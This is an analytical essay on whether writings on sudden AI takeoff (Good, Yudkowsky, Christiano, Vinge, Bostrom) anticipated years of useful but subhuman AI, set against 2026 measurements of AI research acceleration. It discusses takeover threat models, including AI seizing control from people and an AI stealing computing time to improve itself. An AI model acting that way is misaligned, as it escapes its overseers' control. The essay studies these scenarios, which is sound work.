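# Did the writings on sudden AI takeoff foresee years of useful but subhuman AI?

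## What fast takeoff means and what is in dispute

*Takeoff* means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Since 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued that this transition will be very short and happen in one place. Since late 2022, hundreds of millions of people have used language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code. These models help with many tasks but still fall short of skilled people in much of their work. Whether the earlier writers foresaw such a period depends partly on what they meant by a fast takeoff and partly on what we require of a forecast.

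### The intelligence explosion and foom

The argument goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought that mankind's survival depended on building the machine early, and that people would need to invent nothing after it, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later writers usually date the paper to 1965, as does History of Information's reference entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological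 Singularity*.

Good's argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine that already exists. He gave no figure for how long the intelligence explosion would take, and his argument does not depend on what weaker machines could do before then. Yudkowsky opened his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph, but he had already given a speed for the explosion in 2008.

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave his definition in a blog debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), and the definition is on page 235, in a post of 1 December 2008. Yudkowsky thought it likely that at some point AI would go through "a fast, local increase in capability", which he called *foom*. Fast meant "weeks or hours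 rather than years or decades". Local meant that one AI, or one project, would pull away from everyone else. A machine with the mind of an Einstein would not have been enough, because the AI also had to be able to deliver, in a short time, technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules).

Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff because of a feedback loop, which he illustrated with a bond. If the bond pays ten dollars a year and the owner spends the money, the total paid out grows linearly, y = m·t, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. If the owner instead uses every payment to buy more bonds, growth is proportional to the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, where m is now the interest rate, and the total grows exponentially, y = e^(m·t). Human research has so far accumulated knowledge using brains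 that stay about the same. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would feed its output back into the system that produces it.

He did not claim that anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, and he said the loop might stop producing improvements. For example, a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can optimise itself once, run perhaps 50 per cent faster, and never improve again.

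Yudkowsky wrote that most critics doubted takeoff would be fast, whereas Hanson's objection was to the claim that it would be local. Hanson compared a mind to a city. Cities work well because people get many details right, and there is no grand theory of cities that would let one city suddenly get far ahead of the rest. He expected minds to improve the same way.

The definition of foom by itself limits how long the jump lasts, but not how long it takes to begin. "At some point" could mean next year or in fifty years.

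### Fast and slow takeoff

Ten years later, the dispute centred on that wait. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over from Hanson as the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous, widespread acceleration. Christiano thought somebody would work out how to build a slightly worse version of a thing before anybody built the thing itself. This would also apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the whole range of human mental work. Something slightly worse than AGI would come first, and Christiano expected even that to transform the world.

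In a *fast* takeoff, weaker AI has little effect on the world before AGI arrives, compared with what follows, while in a *slow* takeoff it has already transformed the world by then. Christiano also gave a numerical test based on how quickly world output doubles. Other writers call a fast takeoff hard or discontinuous and a slow one soft or continuous.

The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. According to the essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, most people think "slow" refers to calendar time, but Christiano meant that the curve would be smooth. A smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than a sudden one, because weaker AI will have been helping with the research for some time. Christiano headed one passage of his essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress", and he and Yudkowsky argued over that passage in 2021. So a person can expect a slow takeoff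 and also expect it to be over within a few years. The two camps were also closer than their labels suggest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, and Yudkowsky allowed for anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

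Foom is a claim about the jump itself, while fast takeoff, as Christiano framed it, also includes the claim that AI does not change the world very much in the years before the jump. An AI could go foom over a weekend in a world that ordinary AI had already transformed. Someone who believed in foom would therefore have had reason to be surprised by ChatGPT only if they also believed that AI would matter little until the jump.

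The speed of takeoff affects how well people can prepare. Astral Codex Ten explains that if takeoff is slow, people can test AIs somewhat below human level and see how they respond, and governments have time to notice. If it is fast, researchers must make AI safe beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever owns the first AI to take off this way controls the outcome. Believers in a fast takeoff told people not to count on a warning such as a long stretch of useful, weaker AI.

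### The period so far

Mass use of language models began with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though outside developers could already build on GPT-3 in 2020. As of late November 2026, the period of useful but subhuman AI has lasted roughly four years if counted from ChatGPT, or six if counted from GPT-3.

How far the models of late 2026 fall short of people depends on the measure. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the tasks to models. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

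This November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is third-hand and deserves some caution, but the upward trend fits everything else METR has published.

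Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably due in part to how companies train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was right.

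Figures from ordinary work inside AI companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure was 35 per cent. Success varied with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. If the working-week figure refers to METR's usual 50 per cent success rate, the tasks agents complete half the time on the test suite are at least ten times as long as those they complete half the time at OpenAI.

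Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same comparison at a stricter standard, an 80 per cent success rate. From the companies' own data, he estimated that AI could meet that standard on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are more than thirty times higher. Some of the gap comes from how task length is defined, because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might need only a tenth as long. Naam also corrected the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Dividing the METR-based estimates by ten would still leave them more than three times higher than his. Naam attributes the remaining gap to tests favouring tidy tasks, which agrees with what METR found about judgment.

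In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a reading of OpenAI's safety documents, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI places its newest models at "Critical", the top level of its scale for cybersecurity. He also mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, produced with the model Claude and written so that a computer can check it. He had not yet examined the proof. If it is correct, it would be wrong to call Claude "subhuman" without qualification.

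Here *subhuman AI* means AI that falls short of skilled people across the range of their work, even if it beats them at some tasks. By that standard, the models of late 2026 are still subhuman, based on OpenAI's task figures and METR's judgment tasks. Someone who cares only about mathematics or code could reasonably say they no longer are.

It is also uncertain how much longer the period will last. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and in November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The researchers concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this properly, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence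 METR found most informative. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

Christiano now thinks that AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. Mother Jones notes that most people in the AI safety world still expect the extreme dangers to be a few years off, and that many outside it reject the premises. If takeoff did begin in 2027, the period of useful but subhuman AI would have lasted five to seven years. Someone who counts a doubled pace of research as the start of takeoff might say that this period is already over.

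### What counts as having foreseen it

This report's question has at least three parts. Did the writings foresee years in which AI was in use but takeoff had not begun? Did they foresee that the AI of those years would do valuable work for a large part of the public? And did they foresee that these systems would mostly behave well?

A writer could be right about one of the three questions, duration, usefulness or good behaviour, and wrong about the others. Someone who predicted decades of weak AI that never left the laboratory would be right about duration but wrong about usefulness. Someone else might have expected very useful AI, but only for the few months before takeoff. Good behaviour is the trickiest of the three because two people can both expect it from weak systems but disagree about whether it is reassuring.

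On each question, a text can have *predicted* what happened, *permitted* it or *ruled it out*. Suppose a neighbour looks at an old boiler and says that when it fails, it will fail all at once. The boiler then heats the house all winter. His remark permitted that outcome because it described how the boiler would fail but not when. He would have predicted the outcome if he had said that the boiler would last until spring and then fail all at once, and ruled it out if he had said that the boiler would never light again.

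A writer who only allowed for an event earns little credit when it happens, and can lose credibility relative to one who thought it likely. Suppose one writer gave years of useful but subhuman AI an 80 per cent chance, and another, if pressed, would have given it 40. A reader who had trusted them equally should, once those years have happened, favour the first writer's view by two to one, even though the second said nothing false. For writings from 2008 or 2013, it is usually too late to ask for a number, so the reader has to judge from the argument how surprised the writer would have been. Good's paragraph gives almost no basis for that judgment. It starts with the ultraintelligent machine already built, so it is compatible with four years of ChatGPT or with a far longer period.

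## What the 2013 analysis of self-improvement implies about the time before takeoff

Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of foom left open when the jump would begin. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to work out what would make it start, and called the deciding quantity the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. An investment in cognition, such as more computing power, faster computers or better methods of thinking, produces intellectual work, and an AI could put some of that work into improving itself again. In a post introducing the report, Yudkowsky asked whether this process would "die out or blow up".

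If self-improvement dies out, AI can stay in use for any length of time without a takeoff. A theory of the returns on self-improvement therefore also applies to the years before takeoff, whether or not its author was much interested in them.

### The first chain reaction

Yudkowsky explained the question by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, a comparison he had already made in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor from uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it gives off neutrons, which may split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. Adding bricks raises k, because a neutron then has more chances to hit uranium before it escapes. The reaction grows by itself once k is above 1, while below 1 it dies away unless an outside source keeps supplying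 neutrons.

Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team held back the reaction with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. On the afternoon of 2 December Fermi ordered another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

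At that point k was 1.0006. Someone watching only the neutron count would have seen it rise and level off repeatedly, and would have had good reason to expect it to level off again. Fermi knew it would not, because he understood what was happening inside the pile. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood minds nearly that well, so he did not expect anyone to calculate in advance which improvement would push an AI past the threshold.

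The reaction in the pile grew slowly because it depended on delayed neutrons. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the further breakdown of what the split atoms leave behind, and without them k was only 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had brought k to 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. In these terms, foom needs both a k well above 1 and a short delay. The AI therefore has to get its gains from rewriting its own code or renting more computers, because a chip factory takes too long to build.

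Yudkowsky added in a footnote that he did not intend an argument by analogy. The pile illustrates what a threshold is but is not evidence that AI has one.

Yudkowsky then sketched three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Millions of AIs as bright as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one of them would, and they cost more than human workers. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the world economy as it takes on more of the work. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the delay is short, which leads to foom.

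Of the three scenarios, only the combustion clearly includes years of useful AI. In the fizzle, AI is mostly not worth buying. The description of the explosion begins with the first machine that can keep improving itself, so it leaves out whatever weaker machines did before then.

### Two illustrations

Yudkowsky's report contains neither of the following calculations. They are simplified illustrations of how a feedback loop can behave before it explodes.

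Suppose engineers improve an AI by one unit, and the AI uses that improvement to find k further units. Those lead to k² more, then k³, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

With k = 0.5 the total is 2, so the AI doubles what its engineers achieve. With k = 0.9 the total is 10, and at k = 1 the total has no limit. Fermi's plateaus follow the same formula, with stray neutrons in place of the engineers.

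Below the threshold of k = 1, AI multiplies human work, possibly many times over, without causing an intelligence explosion, and progress soon stops if the engineers stop working. How long this period lasts depends on how fast k rises. If k rises from 0.5 to 1 at 0.1 a year, people get five years of increasingly valuable AI. If one discovery takes k from 0.1 to 2, they get almost no time with an AI that is good at research but still below the threshold.

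The second illustration has no sudden discovery in it. Let I be the ability of the AI and t the time in years, and suppose that

dI/dt = 0.05 I².

A more capable AI improves faster, and the effect is stronger than in ordinary compound growth. If I starts at 1, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.05t). The first doubling takes 10 years, which is half the time to the explosion. The value of I then reaches 10 at 18 years and 100 at 19.8 years, and the formula gives infinity at 20 years.

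Ordinary exponential growth at 5 per cent would have reached about 1.65 after ten years. After five years it would be at 1.28 and the other curve at 1.33, and no measure of AI ability is precise enough to tell them apart. So several years of modest progress are equally weak evidence for and against a later explosion.

### Brains, chess programs and Moore's law

Yudkowsky based his belief that k could go far above 1 mainly on human evolution. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains blindly, by keeping useful mutations. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. His rough dates put 3.2 million years between the early hominid *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and us.

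Yudkowsky also argued from brain size. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. When the brain's wiring became more efficient, evolution could have kept the same ability in a smaller brain that used less energy. Brains grew instead, so additional thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky inferred that better methods raise the value of more hardware, and that intelligence had not needed exponentially larger brains. He admitted that he could get hardly any numbers from this argument.

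Hominids could not redesign their own brains, so they lacked the feedback loop Yudkowsky had described in 2008. He reasoned that if steady outside pressure produced steady gains, a mind that supplies its own pressure, and more of it as it improves, should improve at an accelerating rate.

Yudkowsky considered two objections. The first is that people may owe their lead over chimpanzees to a single gain, the ability to pass knowledge on through language, which an AI could not repeat. He replied that it would be odd if such a young species had already crossed every threshold of this kind. The second is that competition among hominids may have put increasing selection pressure on brains in particular, which would hide diminishing returns. He replied with a result from population genetics, that a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through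 a population. If the benefits had become tiny, brain evolution would therefore have nearly stopped.

These are decent arguments against a fizzle just above the human level. They are much less informative about the time before takeoff, because natural selection did all the work and never had to wait for its product to become good enough to help. (Christiano argued in 2018 that the comparison with chimpanzees also misleads people about how useful early AI will be, and Yudkowsky disagreed.)

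Chess supplied evidence for both sides. For a fixed program, each equal gain in rating requires multiplying the computing power, as someone who expects self-improvement to fizzle would predict. But programmers also found better methods. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, a gain of about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that better algorithms yield larger gains than better hardware. However, people wrote both programs, so chess is evidence that large improvements were available, but not that an AI could find them itself.

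Yudkowsky put the feedback argument most simply using Moore's law, by which computing power doubles about every 18 months. Human engineers produced that trend with brains that ran at a constant speed. If the engineers ran on the chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next nine and the one after that four and a half, and computing power would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky did not believe those figures, but he did believe that a trend measured with human researchers would break once the researchers changed. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from observed growth, such as the jumps in economic growth that came with farming and industry, and distrusted explanations built on quantities nobody could measure.

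Despite this argument, Yudkowsky expected Moore's law to play little part in practice, because new chips take years and an AI trying to improve quickly would rewrite its code first. He also called it pointless to use graphs of computing power to predict when AI would arrive, because better algorithms keep changing how much power is needed.

### Timing, local growth and AI that is too weak

Yudkowsky listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably cannot. He was almost as cautious about its length: once an AI began improving without leveling off, it might take "months or years", or days or seconds, to become superintelligent. This is a wider range than he gave in 2008. He was also very unsure what signs of competence such an AI would show along the way.

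He was more definite about AI that is still too weak. He expected a "bottleneck or breakthrough", in which a mind that tries to improve itself either gets stuck without outside help, "like all current AIs", or breaks through into a fast explosion. Some minds in between would improve themselves slowly and steadily, but he thought this border need not be wide and that any mind inside it would be moving towards foom. He also described a world in which AI contributes little to its own progress, and human researchers have to keep pushing, until AI can do computer science about as well as people can.

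He was very uncertain about where the threshold lies. His median guess put it well above an improved compiler and well below many fast copies of von Neumann working together on computer science. An AI at that point might be very good at computer science and still poor at persuading people, so takeoff could begin while AI was still subhuman in the sense used here. That would cut the period of subhuman AI short.

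Yudkowsky came closest to a forecast in a passage about new AI designs. Researchers keep trying designs that search further or more cleverly than any before, and none had yet set off a takeoff. He therefore put the chance that the next such advance would do so at much less than 50 per cent. He thought it much more likely that one of them would do so in the next "N decades", but he gave no value for N.

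Another passage gives a number of years, but only in a thought experiment. Yudkowsky said that if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, it would be astonishing if they needed another ninety to reach the human level, because evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* from nothing than to get from there to modern humans. He then imagined a visitor from the future telling him that it had happened anyway. His best explanation was that the engineers had matched what *Homo erectus* could do without building anything like its mind, and that their method did not carry over to the rest of human ability.

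That explanation fits language models rather well, at least for people who think these models work very differently from brains. But four or six years of subhuman AI is much less than ninety. The thought experiment shows that he expected a fairly short gap between a general mind somewhat below ours and one at our level, and the gap so far is well within what it allows.

Yudkowsky described a spectrum from local to global takeoff. At the local end, a few secretive projects build AIs so different that they cannot exchange improvements, and a lead of seven days grows into permanent control. At the global end, many similar AIs trade their discoveries, and each gets most of its progress from the rest of the economy. He leaned towards the local end, mainly because he expected high returns on self-improvement. He saw chess as evidence for the global end, since programs had improved faster once their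 programmers began to share code, and he conceded that a global takeoff was not "completely unthinkable".

Where a takeoff falls on this spectrum affects how much useful AI to expect before it. At the global end, AIs make money by selling each other improvements, so people would probably notice valuable AI before progress became too fast to follow. A local project, by contrast, needs no customers. Yudkowsky mentioned that an AI might do simple paid work to buy computing time, or might steal it. But in the report's three opening sections, where he argues for a fast takeoff, he never estimated what AI would be worth to the public while it remained stuck.

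### Where the loop stands in 2026

Yudkowsky hoped economists would quantify his question, and nine of them have now tried in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They start from *algorithmic efficiency*, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. They ask how much faster new improvements arrive when efficiency is 1 per cent higher and the number of researchers and computers stays the same.

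If a 1 per cent gain in a technology makes further improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster, the growth rate keeps rising without further help (*self-sustaining acceleration*). If they arrive exactly 1 per cent faster, growth is exponential. If they arrive less than 1 per cent faster, growth slows. These cases correspond roughly to Yudkowsky's explosion, combustion and fizzle, although slowing growth can still produce large gains. Studies of farming and semiconductors put the figure well below 1 per cent. AI differs from tractors and chips in that a better model can also do some of the research, which adds a second feedback loop.

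To find out whether that is enough, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

- **The return on research effort.** They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The gain in research effort from a more capable model.** There is almost no direct evidence on this.
- **The gain in capability from higher efficiency.** They put this at about 6.5, using an index of model ability from the research group Epoch AI.

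For the product to exceed 1, the second number must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

They estimate that each point has been adding about 9 per cent to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is roughly what a 9 per cent gain per point compounds to over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would work out to only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

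The threshold is less certain than the figure of 15 per cent suggests. It depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and the estimates the economists collected range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If algorithms have improved tenfold and research inputs have still only tripled, their formula puts the threshold near 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But the threshold is above 15 per cent if inputs have grown faster than algorithms have improved, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

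Dividing 9 by 15 gives a rough value of 0.6. If k in the first illustration were 0.6, AI would be multiplying its developers' progress by about 2.5. The doubled pace that METR's researchers found at Anthropic in October would correspond to a k of 0.5 if AI help explained all of it. The two values are closer than I would expect from such crude measurements, and both are consistent with a feedback loop that is useful but below the threshold.

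However, a doubled pace would also fit an explosion. In the second illustration, the growth rate has doubled by year ten, halfway to the end. The two cases differ in whether the return is rising, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is. Their 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, so the latest figure could be well above it.

The developers' own figures show a steep rise in their use of AI for coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote all their own code until 2023, copied short pieces from chatbots until 2025, and then began to let agents write whole files. Claude now writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the coding agent came out, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The number of lines each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, a chart reproduced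 by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the rise was sharpest when staff got early access to GPT-6 Astra.

These figures measure code and spending, and a company can write eight times as much code without learning eight times as much about how to build AI. There is also some evidence on the quality of research. When Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

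METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gave a less impressive result. The contestants' 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent speedup took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 of computing each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that agents have made only small contributions so far.

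One reason may be that the easy gains in such a contest run out. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process until another part limits progress. Code that already runs at half its maximum speed can only become twice as fast. Yudkowsky's compiler, which can optimise itself only once, is an extreme example of gains running out.

Delay still matters in 2026. Yudkowsky allowed that slow laboratory equipment might slow self-improvement, as late neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile, but he expected an AI to get its first large gains from code and rented computers. AI companies have depended heavily on new chips. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and experiments took up about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If better algorithms help only on bigger computers,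 even a self-improvement loop above the threshold may be delayed until more data centres are built.

Customers help to pay for those data centres. In the economists' fullest model, better AI earns more money, the money buys computing power, and the computing power makes better AI. Useful subhuman AI helps to cause takeoff in that model, but Yudkowsky's account of a fast takeoff did not depend on its help.

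### How much of a wait the analysis implies

Yudkowsky's report predicts a subcritical period, but only in a limited sense. He placed every AI of 2013 below the critical threshold, thought the next advance would probably leave AI there, and expected people to keep doing most of the work until some later advance changed that. He left the number of decades blank, so there is no prediction to check about how long the period would last.

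"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" is compatible with AI being useful before takeoff, but doesn't predict it. An AI whose k is too low for sustained self-improvement could still serve hundreds of millions of people. However, Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson the outcome in which AI does a growing share of ordinary work, and a reader who found Hanson's picture more convincing would have been less surprised by ChatGPT.

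The present state of AI research is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view that the border between bottleneck and breakthrough is narrow. The current loop doubles the pace of research without running away, which places it between the two, where he expected to find few minds and none for long. The evidence is weak because the doubling is recent and because today's models still depend on human researchers, which counts as a bottleneck by his definition. If k stayed between 0.5 and 0.9 for another ten years, the evidence against a narrow border would be much stronger. If k passed 1 in 2027, he could fairly say that the border had been about as narrow as he thought.

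## Other writings before 2018 that describe useful AI before takeoff

Yudkowsky left the years before takeoff out of his 2008 definition of foom and wrote little about them in his 2013 report. Around 2012, the case for an intelligence explosion usually had three steps: people have a substantial chance of building human-level AI before 2100, vastly more capable AI would then probably follow, and it could destroy everything we value unless somebody controlled it. None of these steps concerns what AI does before it reaches human level, so a reader who knew only this summary could easily conclude that nobody had thought about weaker AI.

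Several writers between 1993 and 2017 described AI in use before takeoff. It is hard to judge how much credit they deserve, because a search of any large literature will turn up some mentions of useful AI, and a writer may have meant one as a forecast, an illustration of another point or an aside. It also matters what kind of AI the writer had in mind. A driverless train and a language model that answers questions on any subject are both useful and subhuman, but they have little else in common.

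### Vinge's symptoms

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when intelligence greater than ours takes over and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. He thought it might come from AI, from close links between people and computers, or from advances in biology.

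Vinge listed "symptoms" that people should notice on the way. "We will see automation replacing higher- and higher-level jobs," he wrote. He said programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design had already freed people from most low-level drudgery. He expected productive work to be done by "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", until the old predictions of mass technological unemployment came true. He also expected ideas to spread faster.

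This is a fairly good forecast. Vinge wrote in the future tense and predicted a trend that readers could check, that software would do increasingly skilled work before the singularity. His timing was less accurate, since his thirty years ended in 2023. His examples were separate tools for separate trades, and he did not suggest that a single program could help both a lawyer and a programmer.

Vinge also expected less of the direct predecessors of the first superhuman machine. He thought the final step would surprise even the researchers, and imagined one of them protesting that all the earlier models had been catatonic and the team had only been adjusting some parameters. In that picture, other software may be doing skilled work all over the economy, but the machines that lead to takeoff do nothing useful until the end. By contrast, the predecessors of today's leading language models had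 millions of users.

Vinge thought that writing the software would probably involve many false starts. In that case, machines would not become self-aware until hardware was substantially more powerful than the human brain. Later writers called this surplus of computing power a *computing overhang*. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) named it and recursive self-improvement as two factors that could make the transition from human to machine control "quite sudden and rapid". If AI is held up by a missing idea, computers keep getting cheaper and more numerous until someone finds it. That person can then run many copies of the new AI at once, or one copy very fast.

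So a long wait can make the jump larger. Someone who believes in an overhang could expect decades without takeoff and still expect it to be sudden, but would have no particular reason to expect useful AI in the meantime. Developers of language models have left less room for such a hardware surplus, because they have been buying chips and training on them for years.

### The village idiot and Einstein

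The best-known argument about how subhuman AI would look to us is in Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which he had drafted by August 2006. He argued that AI may seem to jump in intelligence simply because people use the wrong scale. Among all possible minds, the village idiot and Einstein are almost in the same place, though we think of them as opposite ends of the range. A mouse is far below both, and a superintelligence may be far above both.

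Yudkowsky imagined an AI climbing this longer scale at a steady rate. It passes mice and then chimpanzees, and people still call it dumb because it cannot speak fluently or write scientific papers. Then it crosses the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein in perhaps a month. Observers see a sudden leap, although the AI's rate of progress never changed. Yudkowsky did not find this exact scenario plausible, mainly because he expected self-improvement to go faster than this steady rate.

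Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) supposes that computers gain two IQ points a year, starting at the level of rats in 2020. They would reach the level of chimpanzees in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, average people in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. The 140 points between the village idiot and Einstein would give people seventy years to get used to machines in the human range, and to test and reprogram them. If Einstein were only two points above the village idiot, as Yudkowsky's picture suggests, the same machines would cross the gap in one year.

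The years before 2050 are the same in both cases. Yudkowsky's argument shortens the time during which AI is comparable to people, but not the time it spends below human level. In his version, though, people take little notice of AI during that earlier time, since they call everything below the village idiot dumb. The scenario illustrates a bias and does not include useful AI. Its systems resemble animals of increasing intelligence more than products.

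Language models fit badly on either scale. They have written fluently since at least 2022, and fluent language was one of the two abilities whose absence was supposed to make AI look dumb. Four years later they still fall short of skilled people in much of the work those people do, so they have been in or around the human range for far longer than a month. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the models learned to write like people before they could think like people, and so are still below the village idiot in the respects that matter. That may be right, but if so, a single scale of intelligence is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do at each stage, and his argument depends on such a scale.

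### How fast Bostrom expected takeoff to be

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the most influential book on the subject. In its fourth chapter he asked how long AI would take to go from human level to radically beyond it. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, summarised his answer in *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but did not exclude a slow one.

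Bostrom's moderate takeoff could last several years, though people often remember only the fast one, which takes minutes or days. His "slow" takeoff covers much longer periods than Christiano meant by the word in 2018. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares the two usages and warns that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

All three of Bostrom's durations start at human level. If the AI of late 2026 is still subhuman, his clock has not started, so the years since ChatGPT neither confirm nor contradict his conclusion. Those years bear more directly on his reasons for it. He began with a definition:

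rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and attention. He expected it to rise faster after the *crossover*, his term for the point beyond which the AI contributes most of the effort to improve itself.

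He also thought recalcitrance might fall. For example, someone could find a single missing insight when everything else was ready, or a project might buy many times more hardware. A machine that could read quickly might also absorb the whole internet and soon become much more capable. Like Yudkowsky, he warned that we may misjudge subhuman systems if we see them all as stupid.

A commenter on Grace's summary raised an objection that has held up very well. The commenter asked why a human-level machine that reads so fast would not have "already read most of the internet" while it was still "an incrementally better stupid intelligence". The commenter likewise argued that if more hardware is cheap and helpful, developers should already be using a lot of it.

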